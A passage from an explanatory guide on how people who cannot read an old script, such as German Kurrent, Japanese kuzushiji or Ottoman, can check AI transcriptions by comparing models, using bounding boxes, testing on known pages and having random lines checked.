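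Many misreadings are not random, though, so several models may make the same mistake. An unclear *Rind* is much more likely to become *Kind* than any other word. "Mooss" has one obvious modern spelling, and a sum with a wrong digit has only one correct total. Comparing models is therefore probably least effective at catching modernised spelling and confusion between common words that look alike, and most effective at catching invented text.

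Chung and Wang (2026), in *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR*, counted shared errors in transcription itself. They trained three systems on Manchu, the language of China's last imperial dynasty, and tested them on 753 images of single words. Two were vision-language models based on LLaMA and Pixtral, and the third was a small traditional recogniser. Most of the test sources were handwritten.

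The systems made 28, 32 and 34 errors. If these had been independent, the chance of even one word defeating all three would have been about 5 percent. In fact, all three got seven words wrong, and they gave the same wrong transcription for six of them. Here is how the result compares with Humphries's, treating the most accurate Manchu system as the first reading:

| | English records | Manchu words |
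|---|---|---|
| Words | 10,060 | 753 |
| Errors in the first reading | 139 (1.4%) | 28 (3.7%) |
| Words flagged | 374 (3.7%) | 67 (8.9%) |
| Share of errors caught | 76% | 79% |
| Share of flags that were real errors | 28% | 33% |
| Error rate among agreed words | 0.34% | 0.87% |

The two tests used different languages and models, but in both, comparing readings caught over three quarters of the errors, and words the systems agreed on were wrong about a quarter as often as words overall. These results are better than the 40 percent that Gorbett and colleagues found, partly because a true-or-false judgement leaves only one way to be wrong and partly because both transcription tests compared three systems instead of two. But agreement was still much weaker evidence than it would have been if the systems' errors had been independent. The Manchu figure also depends on only six words, so the true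 rate could be quite different.

Taking the majority reading of each Manchu word cut the errors from 28 to 13, without anyone looking at the page. Chung and Wang also tried a rule that preferred words found in an 18th-century Manchu dictionary, which could settle cases where all three systems differed. That rule left 13 errors as well. It chose the right word in 60 of the 67 disagreements. In five of the other seven, it rejected the right word because the dictionary did not list that form.

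The vote may have succeeded on Manchu words and failed on Colombian law because the three Manchu systems were about equally accurate. Chung and Wang had left out a fourth model after it did worse on a separate set of words. They had also trained the systems on more than 20,000 images of real Manchu words, and about three quarters of the test images showed words from the training vocabulary. Someone with a family letter has only general chatbots, and Humphries does not report how a vote among his three models would have done. If two chatbots read *Kind* ("child") and a third reads *Rind* ("cow"), the woman has some evidence for *Kind*, but all three may be biased towards "child".

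### Adding a traditional recogniser

A traditional recogniser relies much less on which words are likely, so it may get a word right where several chatbots make the same wrong guess. For example, it is less likely to change "Mooss" to "Moose". It also makes different mistakes. On the 18th-century books, Vesalainen and colleagues found that TrOCR, the smaller model made for text recognition, turned "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards". Qwen's mistakes included changing "revolting barons" to "revolted barons", and comparing the two models' readings would flag both errors.

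The Manchu test shows that a traditional recogniser and two vision-language models can work well as a group. We cannot tell how much the recogniser added, because Chung and Wang do not report how many errors the other two models would have shared without it. With suitable training, the small recogniser was nearly as accurate as the best of the much larger vision-language models. It read 95.9 percent of the test words correctly after training on real Manchu words alone, but only 64.3 percent after training on artificial images alone.

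A recogniser trained on the wrong script can be almost useless. *DictaRashi* (2026) compares systems on Rashi script, a style of Hebrew type that printers used for religious commentaries. A recogniser built for the script got 0.86 percent of characters wrong, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best of eight general models, got 2.90 percent wrong. The standard Hebrew versions of Tesseract, a widely used recogniser, got more than 30 percent wrong. They were trained on ordinary square Hebrew letters and mistook Rashi letters for similar-looking square ones. Someone who can't read Hebrew might easily choose the standard version, since its label names the right language.

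A weak partner also produces too many flags. According to Humphries, leading handwriting programs such as Transkribus got about 20 percent of words wrong in handwriting they had not been trained on. On his 10,060 words, such a program would make about 2,000 errors. Even if the comparison exposed all 139 of Gemini's errors, at most one flag in 14 would mark a Gemini error. The woman would have to check about a fifth of the words in a letter she cannot read. A recogniser is a useful partner for her only if it has been trained on Kurrent and reads her letter nearly as well as the chatbots do.

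The two systems must also read the image separately. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of extracting about 124,000 entries from each of two old directories of US doctors. One applied fixed rules to text from commercial recognition software. The other gave Gemini 2.0 Flash both the page images and the same text. In the 1921 directory, the rules found 97.5 percent of the entries that human typists had recorded, and Gemini found 94.1 percent. Combining the two raised the figure to 98.3 percent, but most of the entries the rules had missed were still missing.

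Dahl and colleagues warn that when methods share the same recognised text, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings. The woman would create the same problem if she pasted a recogniser's transcription into the chatbot along with her photo.

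## Tracing each word or character back to the page

When two chatbots disagree about whether a word is *Rind* or *Kind*, the woman with the Kurrent letter has to find that word among 24 lines of handwriting she can't read. Grounding shows her where to look by linking each character, word or line of a transcription to a region of the photo, usually a rectangle called a bounding box. She can compare the strokes inside the box with strokes elsewhere on the page, which takes good eyesight but no knowledge of Kurrent.

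A box is better evidence in some systems than in others. If the software read the word from the ink inside the box, the box shows where the word came from. If it produced the word first and placed the box later, the word can be right and the box wrong, or the reverse.

| How the software makes the link | Is the box part of how it made the reading? |
|---|---|
| It finds each character, then names it | Yes |
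| It finds each line, then reads the line as a whole | Yes for the line, but not for each character |
| A vision-language model generates coordinates along with the text | Not necessarily |
| A second model finds the words after the first has read them | No |

### Finding the characters first

Japanese writers and printers used cursive characters, known as kuzushiji, for more than a thousand years. Schools stopped teaching them after a reform in 1900, so most Japanese people can't read a book printed 150 years ago. Clanuwat, Lamb and Kitamoto (2019), in *KuroNet*, describe a recogniser for such books. KuroNet resizes each page to 640 by 640 pixels and estimates two probabilities across it:

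P(there is a character here, given the page)

P(it is this particular character, given that there is one here)

KuroNet works out which character is present only where it has already detected one, because choosing among about 4,000 characters at every pixel would take too much memory. It then groups neighbouring pixels so that each character gets one name and one place. Every character it produces therefore has a position on the page, though it can misname a character or detect one where there is none. On 394 pages from books not used in its training, 82 percent of the characters it produced were correct, and it correctly found 77 percent of the characters on the pages.

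Later systems did better. Ueki and Kojima (2020), in *Survey on Deep Learning-based Kuzushiji Recognition*, report that the winner of a 2019 contest scored 0.95 on a measure that combines those two percentages, although the contest pages were somewhat easier. The winning model went into miwo, a phone app released in August 2021. Clanuwat and Kitamoto (2021), in *"miwo" AI Kuzushiji Recognition Application for Document Examination*, explain that the user photographs a page and the app lays modern characters over the old ones. The user can also display the boxes, correct a character or look up other examples of it. Another app, Komonjo Camera, lets the user tap a box to edit its text or have the app read it again, according to The Digital Orientalist's *Komonjo Camera, the AI App for Reading Cursive Japanese Characters* (2024).

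The model in miwo returns only characters and their coordinates, so a separate step has to put them in order. Clanuwat and Kitamoto considered a neural network for this but chose simple rules. The network needed more computing power and sometimes made unexpected mistakes that took a lot of work to find. The rules also make mistakes, but in a pattern people can understand.

Putting characters in the right order can matter more than identifying them correctly. Ju, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Framework for Kuzushiji Character Recognition in Japanese Historical Documents*, built a system that finds each character, crops it, identifies it and sorts the results into columns. On 100 test pages, it correctly identified 97.4 percent of the characters it had found, but the final text still had a character error rate of 11.2 percent. A better sorting rule alone had cut the rate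 from 19.3 to 11.6 percent. The rule works from right to left, adding each character to the nearest column if their centres are no more than 0.8 of an average character's width apart and otherwise starting a new column. It fails when a page has separate blocks of text, but a user could see the mistake by following the order of the boxes around the characters.

The last small improvement came from GPT-5.5, which corrected the text without seeing the image. This weakens the connection between the text and the page. If GPT-5.5 replaces a character, a display may still link the new one to the old box, even though GPT-5.5 inferred it from the surrounding text.

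### Reading a line at a time

Many recognisers find a whole line and transcribe it at once. They don't have to decide where one character ends and the next begins, but they give the user only a box around the line, with no boxes around individual characters. Software can sometimes recover the characters' positions. Ueki and Kojima describe a contest team whose model identified three characters in an image, in no particular order. The team then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer, to find each character and put the three in order. These positions come from the model that did the reading, but they show which areas influenced its answer, and those may not match the characters' exact outlines.

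According to *みんなで翻刻OCRについて* ("About Minna de Honkoku OCR"), the software on the Japanese transcription platform Minna de Honkoku first marks the lines and their order, and users can adjust both before it reads the text. Someone who can't read the characters may still notice that the marking cuts a line in half.

Ju and colleagues compared their system with a line reader from Japan's National Diet Library. On the 100 test pages, the line reader had an error rate of 12.7 percent and their system had 11.2 percent. The gap was wider on books that their system had not seen in training, where the line reader had an error rate of 22.6 percent and their system had 12.6 percent. The two systems had learned from different data, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from working character by character.

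### Asking a model for coordinates

A user can ask a vision-language model for the position of each line or word. The model generates each box as four numbers, the same way it generates text, and nothing ensures that the box surrounds the ink that led to the words.

In *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents*, Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026) had five systems draw boxes around the lines on 48 pages. They graded a page as good if the boxes fit tightly, were in the right place and covered almost all the text.

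| System | Type | Good pages, all 48 | Good pages, 14 Arabic and French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Document AI | Document reader | 47 | 13 |
| Surya | Document reader | 46 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Vision-language model | 28 | 10 |
| Tesseract | Traditional recogniser | 24 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Vision-language model | 6 | 0 |

Gemini found the text on 47 pages, but it often drew one box around a whole paragraph, which is correct but little help to someone looking for one word. Qwen's boxes missed a lot of text or were badly misplaced on 12 of the 14 Arabic and French pages.

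A model can also identify the right item but point beside it. In *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models artificial web pages in 10 languages and asked where to click to carry out an instruction. GPT-5 gave a point inside the right button or field 10.6 percent of the time. When asked for the words on the target instead, it scored 94 out of 100. Its points typically missed by 33 pixels on an image 800 pixels high. At that size, a letter with 24 lines would have about 33 pixels per line, so a miss like this could send the woman to the line above or below.

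On the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 87.1 percent of the time and the largest Qwen3-VL model 89.2 percent, both much better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. But the test used clean web pages with separate buttons, and words in old handwriting are harder to locate.

De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, tested whether models could answer a question about a document and mark the part of the page that supported the answer. They scored each box by its overlap with the correct one:

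overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

A box counted as right if its overlap with the correct box was at least 0.5. This is fairly strict, since a box of the right size scores 0.5 if it sits a third of its height too low. On one set of scanned documents, the best general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered 72.9 percent of questions correctly but got both the answer and the box right on only 29.3 percent. About three in five of its correct answers came with a wrong box. When De Grandis and colleagues supplied the correct answer and asked only for its location, the box score was still 51 out of 100.

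Training on examples with boxes raised a smaller Qwen model's box score from 14.6 to 75.3, although its answers became slightly less accurate. *ExStrucTiny* (2026) tested models on extracting details from documents and found even weaker grounding, with an average overlap of at most 14.4 percent.

Models can also differ in how much of the page they mark. *ViDoRe V3* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro tended to box a single line or table cell, while Qwen3-VL boxed whole paragraphs or sections. Qwen's larger boxes scored better partly because they were more likely to overlap the correct area. In multi-page documents, Gemini often gave coordinates that would have been right on the previous or next page. A user can avoid that mistake by uploading one page at a time.

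### Finding the words afterwards

Humphries's tool ArchivePearl locates disputed words on the page after transcribing it. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares the three transcriptions, then marks each disputed word in the text and the matching place on the image, as Humphries explains in Generative History. Humphries designed the display for people who can read the handwriting, and says each check takes them a few seconds. They would probably notice a marker on the wrong word, but someone who can't read the handwriting might compare the wrong strokes without realizing it. Humphries doesn't report how often the markers are in the right place.

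Other systems also add the link after a model has answered. Chen, Giovannini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, built a separate module that predicts a box on the page for another model's answer. It works even with commercial models whose internal calculations are secret. *DRISHTIKON* (2025) instead searches the page for text that matches the answer, allowing for small differences. If an answer has no match, the user has a reason to suspect that the model invented it. But a misread name can still get a convincing box, because the method accepts near matches.

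*GutenOCR* (2026) describes a model that can find a given phrase on the page or read only the text inside a box the user draws. If the model finds *Kind* in one spot but reads *Rind* when given a box around that spot, the user knows the word is doubtful.

### What a non-reader can check

A user can begin by looking for writing with no box around it, which the software may have skipped. On the 100 Japanese pages, Ju and colleagues' system missed about 6.5 percent of the characters and misnamed 2.6 percent of those it found. Missed characters were therefore more than twice as common as misnamed ones, and anyone could spot them without reading Japanese.

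This check works only if the boxes are tight, because a box around a whole paragraph covers every word in it, including any that the transcription leaves out. Alsubhi and colleagues also measured how much of the page's ink lay inside boxes and how much of the boxes' area contained ink. On a score combining the two, Gemini and Surya were almost equal, at 79.5 and 79.6 out of 100, though Surya had far more good pages. Ink outside the boxes is not always an error, since KuroNet, for example, is designed to ignore the small pronunciation notes between columns of Japanese text.

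The user can then look for text in the AI's reading that isn't on the page. Its box may sit on a blank patch, a stain or an owner's seal. Ju and colleagues found that their software sometimes mistook stains for characters and split one long stroke into several, so they discarded boxes with very low confidence scores. A box added by a second model is weaker evidence that the words are real, because that model may draw a box even when the words are not there.

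Counts and order are also easy to compare. If a column has twelve separate signs, an exact transcription should normally have twelve characters. A user who knows which way the script runs can follow the boxes and see whether the software has jumped between columns.

A user can test a reading by comparing a doubtful character with similar ones elsewhere in the text. The woman wants to know whether the word transcribed as *Kind* really starts with *K* or with *R*. Suppose the transcription also has *Regen* ("rain") and *Kirche* ("church"). Few other German words would fit in those places, so she can be fairly confident about their first letters. She can crop all three capitals, put them side by side and see which of the two the doubtful one resembles. This gives her better evidence than asking a chatbot why it chose *Kind*, because she can judge the shapes herself.

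A published chart helps when the page has no suitable word to compare. The man with the Ottoman deed can check a year against a chart of the ten digits. He should check that the app's digits have the same values, even if they look different, because models sometimes replace Eastern Arabic digits with Western ones. When Alsubhi and colleagues tested Gemini on 10 mathematical expressions, it gave the correct numbers in 8 but kept the Eastern digits in only 3. For Japanese, one University of Tokyo database has 280,000 images of about 6,000 characters. A cursive sign may look much like several entries, so a user should look up the likely alternatives as well as the app's answer.

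She can also test whether a word depends on the ink in its box. De Grandis and colleagues used this idea to find which part of a document supported an answer. They covered one region at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became:

effect of a region = log(perplexity with it covered) − log(perplexity with it visible)

Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, so a region mattered if covering it raises perplexity a lot. In a test with two models, covering the chosen region reduced the average log-probability of the answer about four times as much as covering a random one.

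The woman can do a rough version of this by covering the disputed word with a strip of paper, taking another photo and asking for a transcription in a new chat. If the model still writes *Kind*, it can supply that word from context alone, so its first reading is weak evidence of what is written there. The word might still be *Kind*, and she would have to compare the letter shapes to find out. De Grandis and colleagues did not test this on handwriting.

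### A Japanese caption, sign by sign

Suppose an old print of a flower has a caption of seven cursive signs in a single column, spelling *akaki asakaho*, an old way of writing "red morning glory". An app produces only six syllables, *a-ka-ki-a-u-ha*. The second column of this invented example gives the correct readings, which the owner doesn't have because she can't read the signs.

| Sign | Correct reading | App's reading | What the owner can see |
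|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | It matches a shape for *a* on a chart, which comes from the Chinese character 安 |
| 2 | ka | ka | It matches the chart |
| 3 | ki | ki | It matches the chart |
| 4 | a | a | It looks different from sign 1, but the chart has this shape for *a* too, from the character 阿 |
| 5 | sa | none | There is ink but no box |
| 6 | ka | u | It looks the same as sign 2, which the app read as *ka* |
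| 7 | ho | ha | It could be the chart's *ha* or its *ho* |

She can see from the missing box that the app has skipped a sign. She can crop the photo to that sign and ask again, or search the chart for it. Signs 2 and 6 should probably have the same reading, and *ka* is consistent with the chart. She might have taken sign 4 for a mistake if she had not known that one syllable can have several shapes.

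She can't tell whether the last sign is *ha* or *ho*, because the modern letters differ by one short stroke, which a brush can easily blur. If she corrects the other two mistakes, the caption ends in *asakaha*, an old spelling of the name Asakawa. Even someone who knows Japanese might take it for the artist's name.

### Where matching signs fails

The same shape can have more than one correct reading. Clanuwat and colleagues describe a simple line that can stand for several characters, depending on what comes before it. Some shapes can also be read either as a Chinese character with a meaning or as a letter for a sound. Clanuwat and Kitamoto say that people use context to decide between these, while their model, given nearly identical shapes, tends to output whichever reading was more common in its training data. Different readings of the same shape are therefore worth checking but don't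 prove that the AI made a mistake.

Comparing similar signs does not catch consistent mistakes. If an app reads every *ka* as *u*, the readings will match each other but all be wrong. KuroNet also sometimes confuses Chinese characters that share parts. These errors are hard to spot because the box is in the right place, the count is correct and the shape looks close to the chart. Rare characters are even harder to check, because the chart may have only one example. In the public Japanese data set that Ueki and Kojima describe, 790 of 4,328 character types had just one image.

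Letter boxes are hard to draw in joined handwriting because a reader often has to recognise a letter to know where it ends, a problem known as Sayre's paradox. In Kurrent, *e* and *n* are both short pairs of strokes, so the same row of strokes may fit different letters depending on where the software divides it. A wrong reading can therefore still have a neat box around each letter. The woman should rely more on word boxes than on letter boxes, and compare distinctive shapes such as capitals or tall letters.

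Abbreviations also break the match between ink and text. If the model expands *d. J.* to *der Jüngere* ("the younger"), most of the letters in the transcription aren't on the page. A display can link the whole phrase to the two letters, but the link doesn't show that the expansion is right. Asking the model to keep abbreviations as written makes the comparison simpler.

Reading order can also depend on more than position. Clanuwat and colleagues show Japanese text that wraps around illustrations, and personal letters in which the reader has to follow the thickness of the brush strokes as well as their arrangement. A user who expects simple columns might reject a correct order.

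Translations are harder to trace because words move, merge and split. When *Wir haben das Rind im März verloren* is translated as "We lost the cow in March", "lost" corresponds to both *haben* and *verloren*, the second and last German words. If a display links "lost" only to *haben*, *verloren* seems untranslated. Turkish usually puts the verb at the end, so the man with the Ottoman deed would find even more words out of place. He should ask for boxes on a transcription in the original script and check the translation separately.

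### Whether the displays help people find mistakes

None of these projects tested whether people who can't read a script find more mistakes when shown boxes. The closest evidence comes from Clanuwat and Kitamoto, who showed an early version of miwo at a Keio University museum in 2021 and changed the app after hearing from visitors. They realised it looked fully automatic because users had no way to correct it. They added a correction tool partly to make clear that the AI could be wrong, but didn't measure whether this made people more careful.

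The public reaction to miwo suggests why a test would be useful. Thousands of people commented on the app. Many praised it for reading characters they couldn't, while others complained that it could hardly read at all. Clanuwat and Kitamoto explain that almost any reading impresses someone who can read none of the page, while an expert sees the mistakes, and they admit that this leads people to overrate the app somewhat. The app's model was also trained mainly on printed books, so it did worse on the handwritten documents and scrolls that many people photographed.

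The Digital Orientalist's *Practicing Reading Cursive Japanese with Miwo* (2022) describes how one person used the app to study the script. Such practice might eventually help users find mistakes, but a personal account can't show how many they would catch.

Boxes could also make people trust a wrong reading more, because a page with a neat box around every character looks as if it has been checked. As with the highlighted paths in the maze experiments, boxes should reduce overreliance only where they let the user recognise a mistake. A user who can't read the script can still notice ink with no box around it, but a misnamed character looks much the same in its box as a correct one.

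### Keeping the machine's reading beside the correction

A project on Armenian inscriptions shows how an archive can let users see which readings a person has checked. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (Vidal-Gorène, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an online edition of ten printed volumes, with nearly 7,600 records of inscriptions from the 5th to the 18th century. Some of the stones no longer exist, so the books may be the only remaining evidence of their inscriptions.

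The system uses a detector to find drawings of the inscriptions, a recogniser to read the printed text, and Gemini 3 Flash, which also receives the page image, to organise the text into records. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues kept the recogniser partly to limit invented text. Automatic checks then flag gaps in the numbering, repeated characters and unpaired brackets.

Each record appears beside a scan of its page. When specialists correct a record, the platform keeps the machine's version separately, and users can export either or both to see exactly what a person changed. However, the platform links each record only to its page and drawing, and doesn't link each letter to its place in the scan. It also reads the printed books rather than the stones, so it repeats any mistakes the original editors made.

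By November 2026, specialists had checked the text of 39 records. The character error rate was 6.7 percent, or 2.4 percent excluding the brackets and other marks that editors use to show damaged or restored text. Most mistakes involved these thin marks. In 52 places, for example, the system confused a bracket for restored text with one for an editor's correction. This could mislead a historian about which letters were on the stone, but someone who can't read Armenian could catch it by comparing the brackets' shapes.

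The drawings needed correction more often. Specialists had examined 36 of the drawings' boxes, accepting 22, redrawing 13 and rejecting one. The system also had to match each record to its drawing. It did this automatically for 46 percent of records and found no drawing for 15 percent. For the other 39 percent, it found several candidates and left the choice to a person.

The proofreaders chose which records to check first, so the error rates may not apply to the whole collection. For more than 99 percent of the records, users still have only the machine's reading and the scan beside it.

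## Testing the model on known pages and having a sample checked

A user can also test a model on a page that has a published transcription and is similar in hand, language and period to the one she wants read. She has the model read the page and compares its reading with the transcription. Both are typed, so she doesn't need to be able to read the page itself.

The woman with the Kurrent letter could look on a German archive's website for family letters from about 1890 that have already been transcribed. She should use the same chatbot and instruction as for her own letter, and an image of similar quality, because a sharp archive scan is easier to read than a phone photo. A word processor's comparison tool will then show her every difference between the chatbot's reading and the archive's transcription. For larger tests, Transkribus' *computing accuracy* explains how the program calculates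 the error rate for each page and the average.

She should count the mistakes that matter to her. Suppose the test pages have 40 names and the model gets four wrong. If her own letter is about as hard to read and has six names, the chance that the model read all six correctly is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Since the test doesn't show which names in her letter are wrong, she shouldn't copy any of them into a family tree without another source.

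The test pages have to be similar to her own. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested a Transkribus model made for 18th-century Russian print. The model's published character error rate was 2.4 percent, but it was 26.9 percent on 100 pages from other Russian books of that century.

Published transcriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. Semnani and colleagues examined 50 examples from their collection and found two reference transcriptions that left out part of the page. An editor may have modernised the spelling, which makes a faithful reading look wrong. If a whole paragraph differs, the user should compare the length of both texts with the page before concluding that the model is wrong.

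### When the model already knows the text

In January 2026, staff at the University of Virginia Library tested four chatbots on documents from its collections. ChatGPT transcribed the first page of a copy of the Koran from 1800 (Minturn 2026, *Gamechanger*). Dimitri Kastritsis, a librarian who knows the passage by heart, saw no mistakes, but wondered how much of the transcription came from the page and how much from the model's training.

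Researchers call it contamination when the test text, or part of it, was in the model's training data. A model trained on many copies of a text can produce it from a few recognisable words, so a perfect score may be no evidence of how well the model reads the handwriting.

*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, 2026) measured the effect in models that translate Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. Of 50 test sentences, 16 had translations that also appeared in the training data, apart from small differences such as punctuation. On a 100-point scale of overlap with the published translation, one model scored 83.8 on those 16 sentences and 37.3 on the other 34. These were small models trained only for this task, so the gap may differ for a chatbot.

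Most of the repeated sentences were stock medical instructions, such as *Werde gekocht* ("be cooked"), which appeared 87 times in the training data. When Toutou and colleagues removed the documents the test sentences came from and retrained a model, its score on the 16 sentences fell only from 77.9 to 73.3, partly because half of the translations also appeared in other documents. Wills, deeds and parish registers are full of stock phrases too. A model can get the opening of a will right even when it can barely read the handwriting, so a user should score the names, amounts and unusual sentences separately.

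She can reduce the risk by choosing a page that few people have copied, such as a village's accounts instead of a famous person's letter. An edition published after the model's training data ends is better still, though she should turn off web search so that the chatbot can't look it up. She should also leave out the title and the archive's reference number. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models did better on a test of questions about images when the prompt named the test.

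Another good choice is a passage where the manuscript departs from a well-known text. Suppose a German copyist left the word *täglich* ("daily") out of the Lord's Prayer, and the published edition records the omission. If the model's transcription includes *täglich*, the word came from the familiar prayer, not the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that vision-language models do worse than traditional recognisers on altered text, so this is a demanding test.

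A user can also test the model's memory directly. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a set of Korean exam questions with images, tested three leading models by giving them the first 35 percent of a question and asking for the rest. The models mostly refused or produced something inaccurate, even with the exam's name and year as a hint. The woman could paste in the first third of a published transcription, without the photo, and ask the chatbot to continue it. If it continues word for word, she needs a different page. If it can't, the page is probably safer to use, but the photo might still prompt the chatbot to recall a passage that the opening words didn't.

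Bui and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had memorised the published translations of their medieval Latin lines, and could not retrieve them from the model. They also point out that a model that had memorised the translations would have matched them far more closely when given a perfect transcription.

### A test on Russian books kept offline

Levchenko's study shows how much work it can take to test a model on pages that were not in its training data. The test set has 1,029 pages from 428 Russian books of the later 18th century, all in a limited-access collection. Nobody had published these scans or run recognition software on them before, and Levchenko kept them offline while companies were training the models. One expert corrected every page by hand. A second person checked 500 lines and agreed exactly on 98.6 percent of them.

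These precautions apply to the scans and their transcriptions, but not necessarily to the works themselves. The books include fiction, religion and history, and a model's training data could include modern editions of some of them. That would help the model guess words, though probably not the old spelling.

The books use the Civil font, which Peter the Great introduced when he simplified the Russian alphabet. The font kept some letters that Russian has since dropped and left out others that medieval scribes had used. Levchenko therefore added two measures to the usual error rates. The Historical Character Preservation Rate shows how well a model keeps the old letters that belong on the page, and the Archaic Insertion Rate shows how often it wrongly adds even older ones. The table gives results for five of the 12 models when reading whole pages.

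| Model | Characters wrong, average | Lowest and highest for one document | Old letters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4% | 0.1% and 21.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 5.8% | 0.8% and 86.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.3% | 0.6% and 51.4% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 1.9% and 40.1% | 20.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.9% | 2.1% and 97.0% | 42.2% |

Every model did worse on the old letters than on the text as a whole. The models often made the spelling more archaic, although Levchenko had expected them to modernise it. In 59 percent of files, GPT-4o added letters that had already gone out of use by the time of the text, so a transcription can look more authentic than the page. Levchenko suggests that models learn to associate rare letters with old texts in general, without learning which period each letter belongs to.

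All of these models are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores. The woman could adapt it to her letter. Germans in 1890 still wrote *Thür* for "door", which later became *Tür*, but had mostly stopped writing *seyn* for *sein* ("to be"). She could search for these words in both the published transcription and the model's. If the model has *Tür* where the published transcription has *Thür*, it is modernising the spelling. If it has *seyn* where the published transcription has *sein*, it is making the spelling look older than it was.

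Known pages can also help her choose whether to give a chatbot whole pages or single lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3.4 percent of characters wrong with whole pages and 9.4 percent with single lines, while Claude 3.7 did better with single lines (5.6 percent wrong, compared with 7.3 percent for whole pages). Each model's results varied widely, so one page is not enough to decide. Levchenko estimates that adapting the method to another kind of old print usually takes a trial of 10 to 20 pages.

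Levchenko has since put 100 of the pages online with their correct transcriptions. Other researchers can now check the work, but future models may train on those pages, which would spoil them as a test.

### Inputs with nothing to read

Some tests don't need a published transcription, because the user already knows what a good answer would look like.

| What the user sends | Good answer | Bad answer | What the bad answer shows |
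|---|---|---|---|
| A request to transcribe a letter, with no photo | There is no image | A transcription | The model can invent a whole letter |
| A blank margin | No text, or a description of the paper | Words | It produces text without any ink |
| A known page with one line blurred beyond reading | The rest of the page, with the gap marked | A complete text | It fills gaps without saying so |
| A recipe, with the description "my great-grandfather's will" | The recipe | Phrases from a will | The description can override the page |

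The first test is worth doing because uploads sometimes fail. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60 percent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in tests, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

Blank areas cause trouble even for software that reads text well. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which compares models on 2,165 pages from old natural-history books, warns that a model can be accurate on full pages and still invent large amounts of text on nearly empty ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, says that blank pages had to be identified from the images because the recognition software sometimes produced text for them. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that training leads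 some document models to produce output whatever the image contains.

If a model describes the physical paper when shown an empty page, that is not a failure. When Source Library compared readings of different scans of the same pages, it found that a model might mark an empty page as blank in one scan and describe the paper in another.

A user can test how the model handles an unreadable line by blurring part of a page whose text she knows. If the model restores the exact words, either it guessed them from context or the text was in its training data. If it writes different words, it has invented them. Semnani and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model that couldn't read an 18th-century Dutch letter produced text such as *Dit is een brief* ("This is a letter").

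Training can make a model less likely to invent answers when parts of a document are unreadable. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a test with artificially damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, in which the researchers had marked which parts were readable. After special training, a small Qwen model avoided invented answers more often than GPT-4o, by about 28 percentage points. A user therefore can't assume that two chatbots will treat a damaged patch the same way.

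The evidence on misleading descriptions comes from photographs. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) showed six models 499 pictures of odd scenes and asked questions whose common-sense answers were wrong. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3 percent with the picture alone and 7.9 percent with an added false sentence that supported the common-sense answer. The other five models scored higher with the false sentence, perhaps because that prompt also included an instruction to trust the picture. The wording of the false sentences also mattered. GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent on a smaller set of pictures when a different AI model wrote them.

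Lai and Huang also had the models describe the picture before seeing the false sentence. GPT-5.1 then scored 84.2 percent, and four of the six models did best with this approach. The woman can similarly ask for a plain transcription before telling the chatbot about her family. Giving the background first may help a model read unusual handwriting, so she could try both orders on a known page.

Failing any of these tests is a clear warning, but passing is weaker evidence that the model's readings are accurate. A model that correctly reports a blank margin can still misread *Rind* ("cow") as *Kind* ("child").

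### Having a person check random lines

Known pages show how well a model reads documents like the user's. To check the model's reading of her own document, she needs someone who can read it, and she may be able to pay for only a few hours of that person's time. Suppose the woman also inherits a 200-page Kurrent diary with 24 lines per page, or 4,800 lines in total. A reader could check a random sample of those lines.

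If a share p of the lines is wrong, the chance that n random lines are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

| Random lines checked, all correct | Share of lines that could still be wrong | Wrong lines in the diary |
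|---|---|---|
| 30 | up to 10% | up to 480 |
| 100 | up to 3% | up to 144 |
| 300 | up to 1% | up to 48 |

These limits have 95 percent confidence. If more than 10 percent of the lines were wrong, fewer than one in 20 samples of 30 lines would contain no errors. The true error rate may be much lower than the limit, or zero. If the reader finds one wrong line, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two, about 6.3. Two wrong lines in 60 mean that up to about 10 percent of the diary's lines could be wrong.

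The rule works only if the lines are chosen at random. The woman should number all the lines and pick the sample with a random number generator, because the first pages may be neater than the rest. She also shouldn't take all thirty lines from one page, since a model can read one page well and the next badly.

*Test samples* (Heigl, 2020) describes how a project on court records from the Baltic region tested its model. The team took 600 pages at regular intervals from about 16,500 that the software had not trained on. Transkribus then picked 900 random lines from those 600 pages, and people transcribed them. Heigl advises choosing at least as many lines as there are pages in the selection. The project's guide to the tool, *Compare Samples* (Rechtsprechung im Ostseeraum), gives an example in which such a sample predicted a character error rate of between 2.9 and 4.7 percent.

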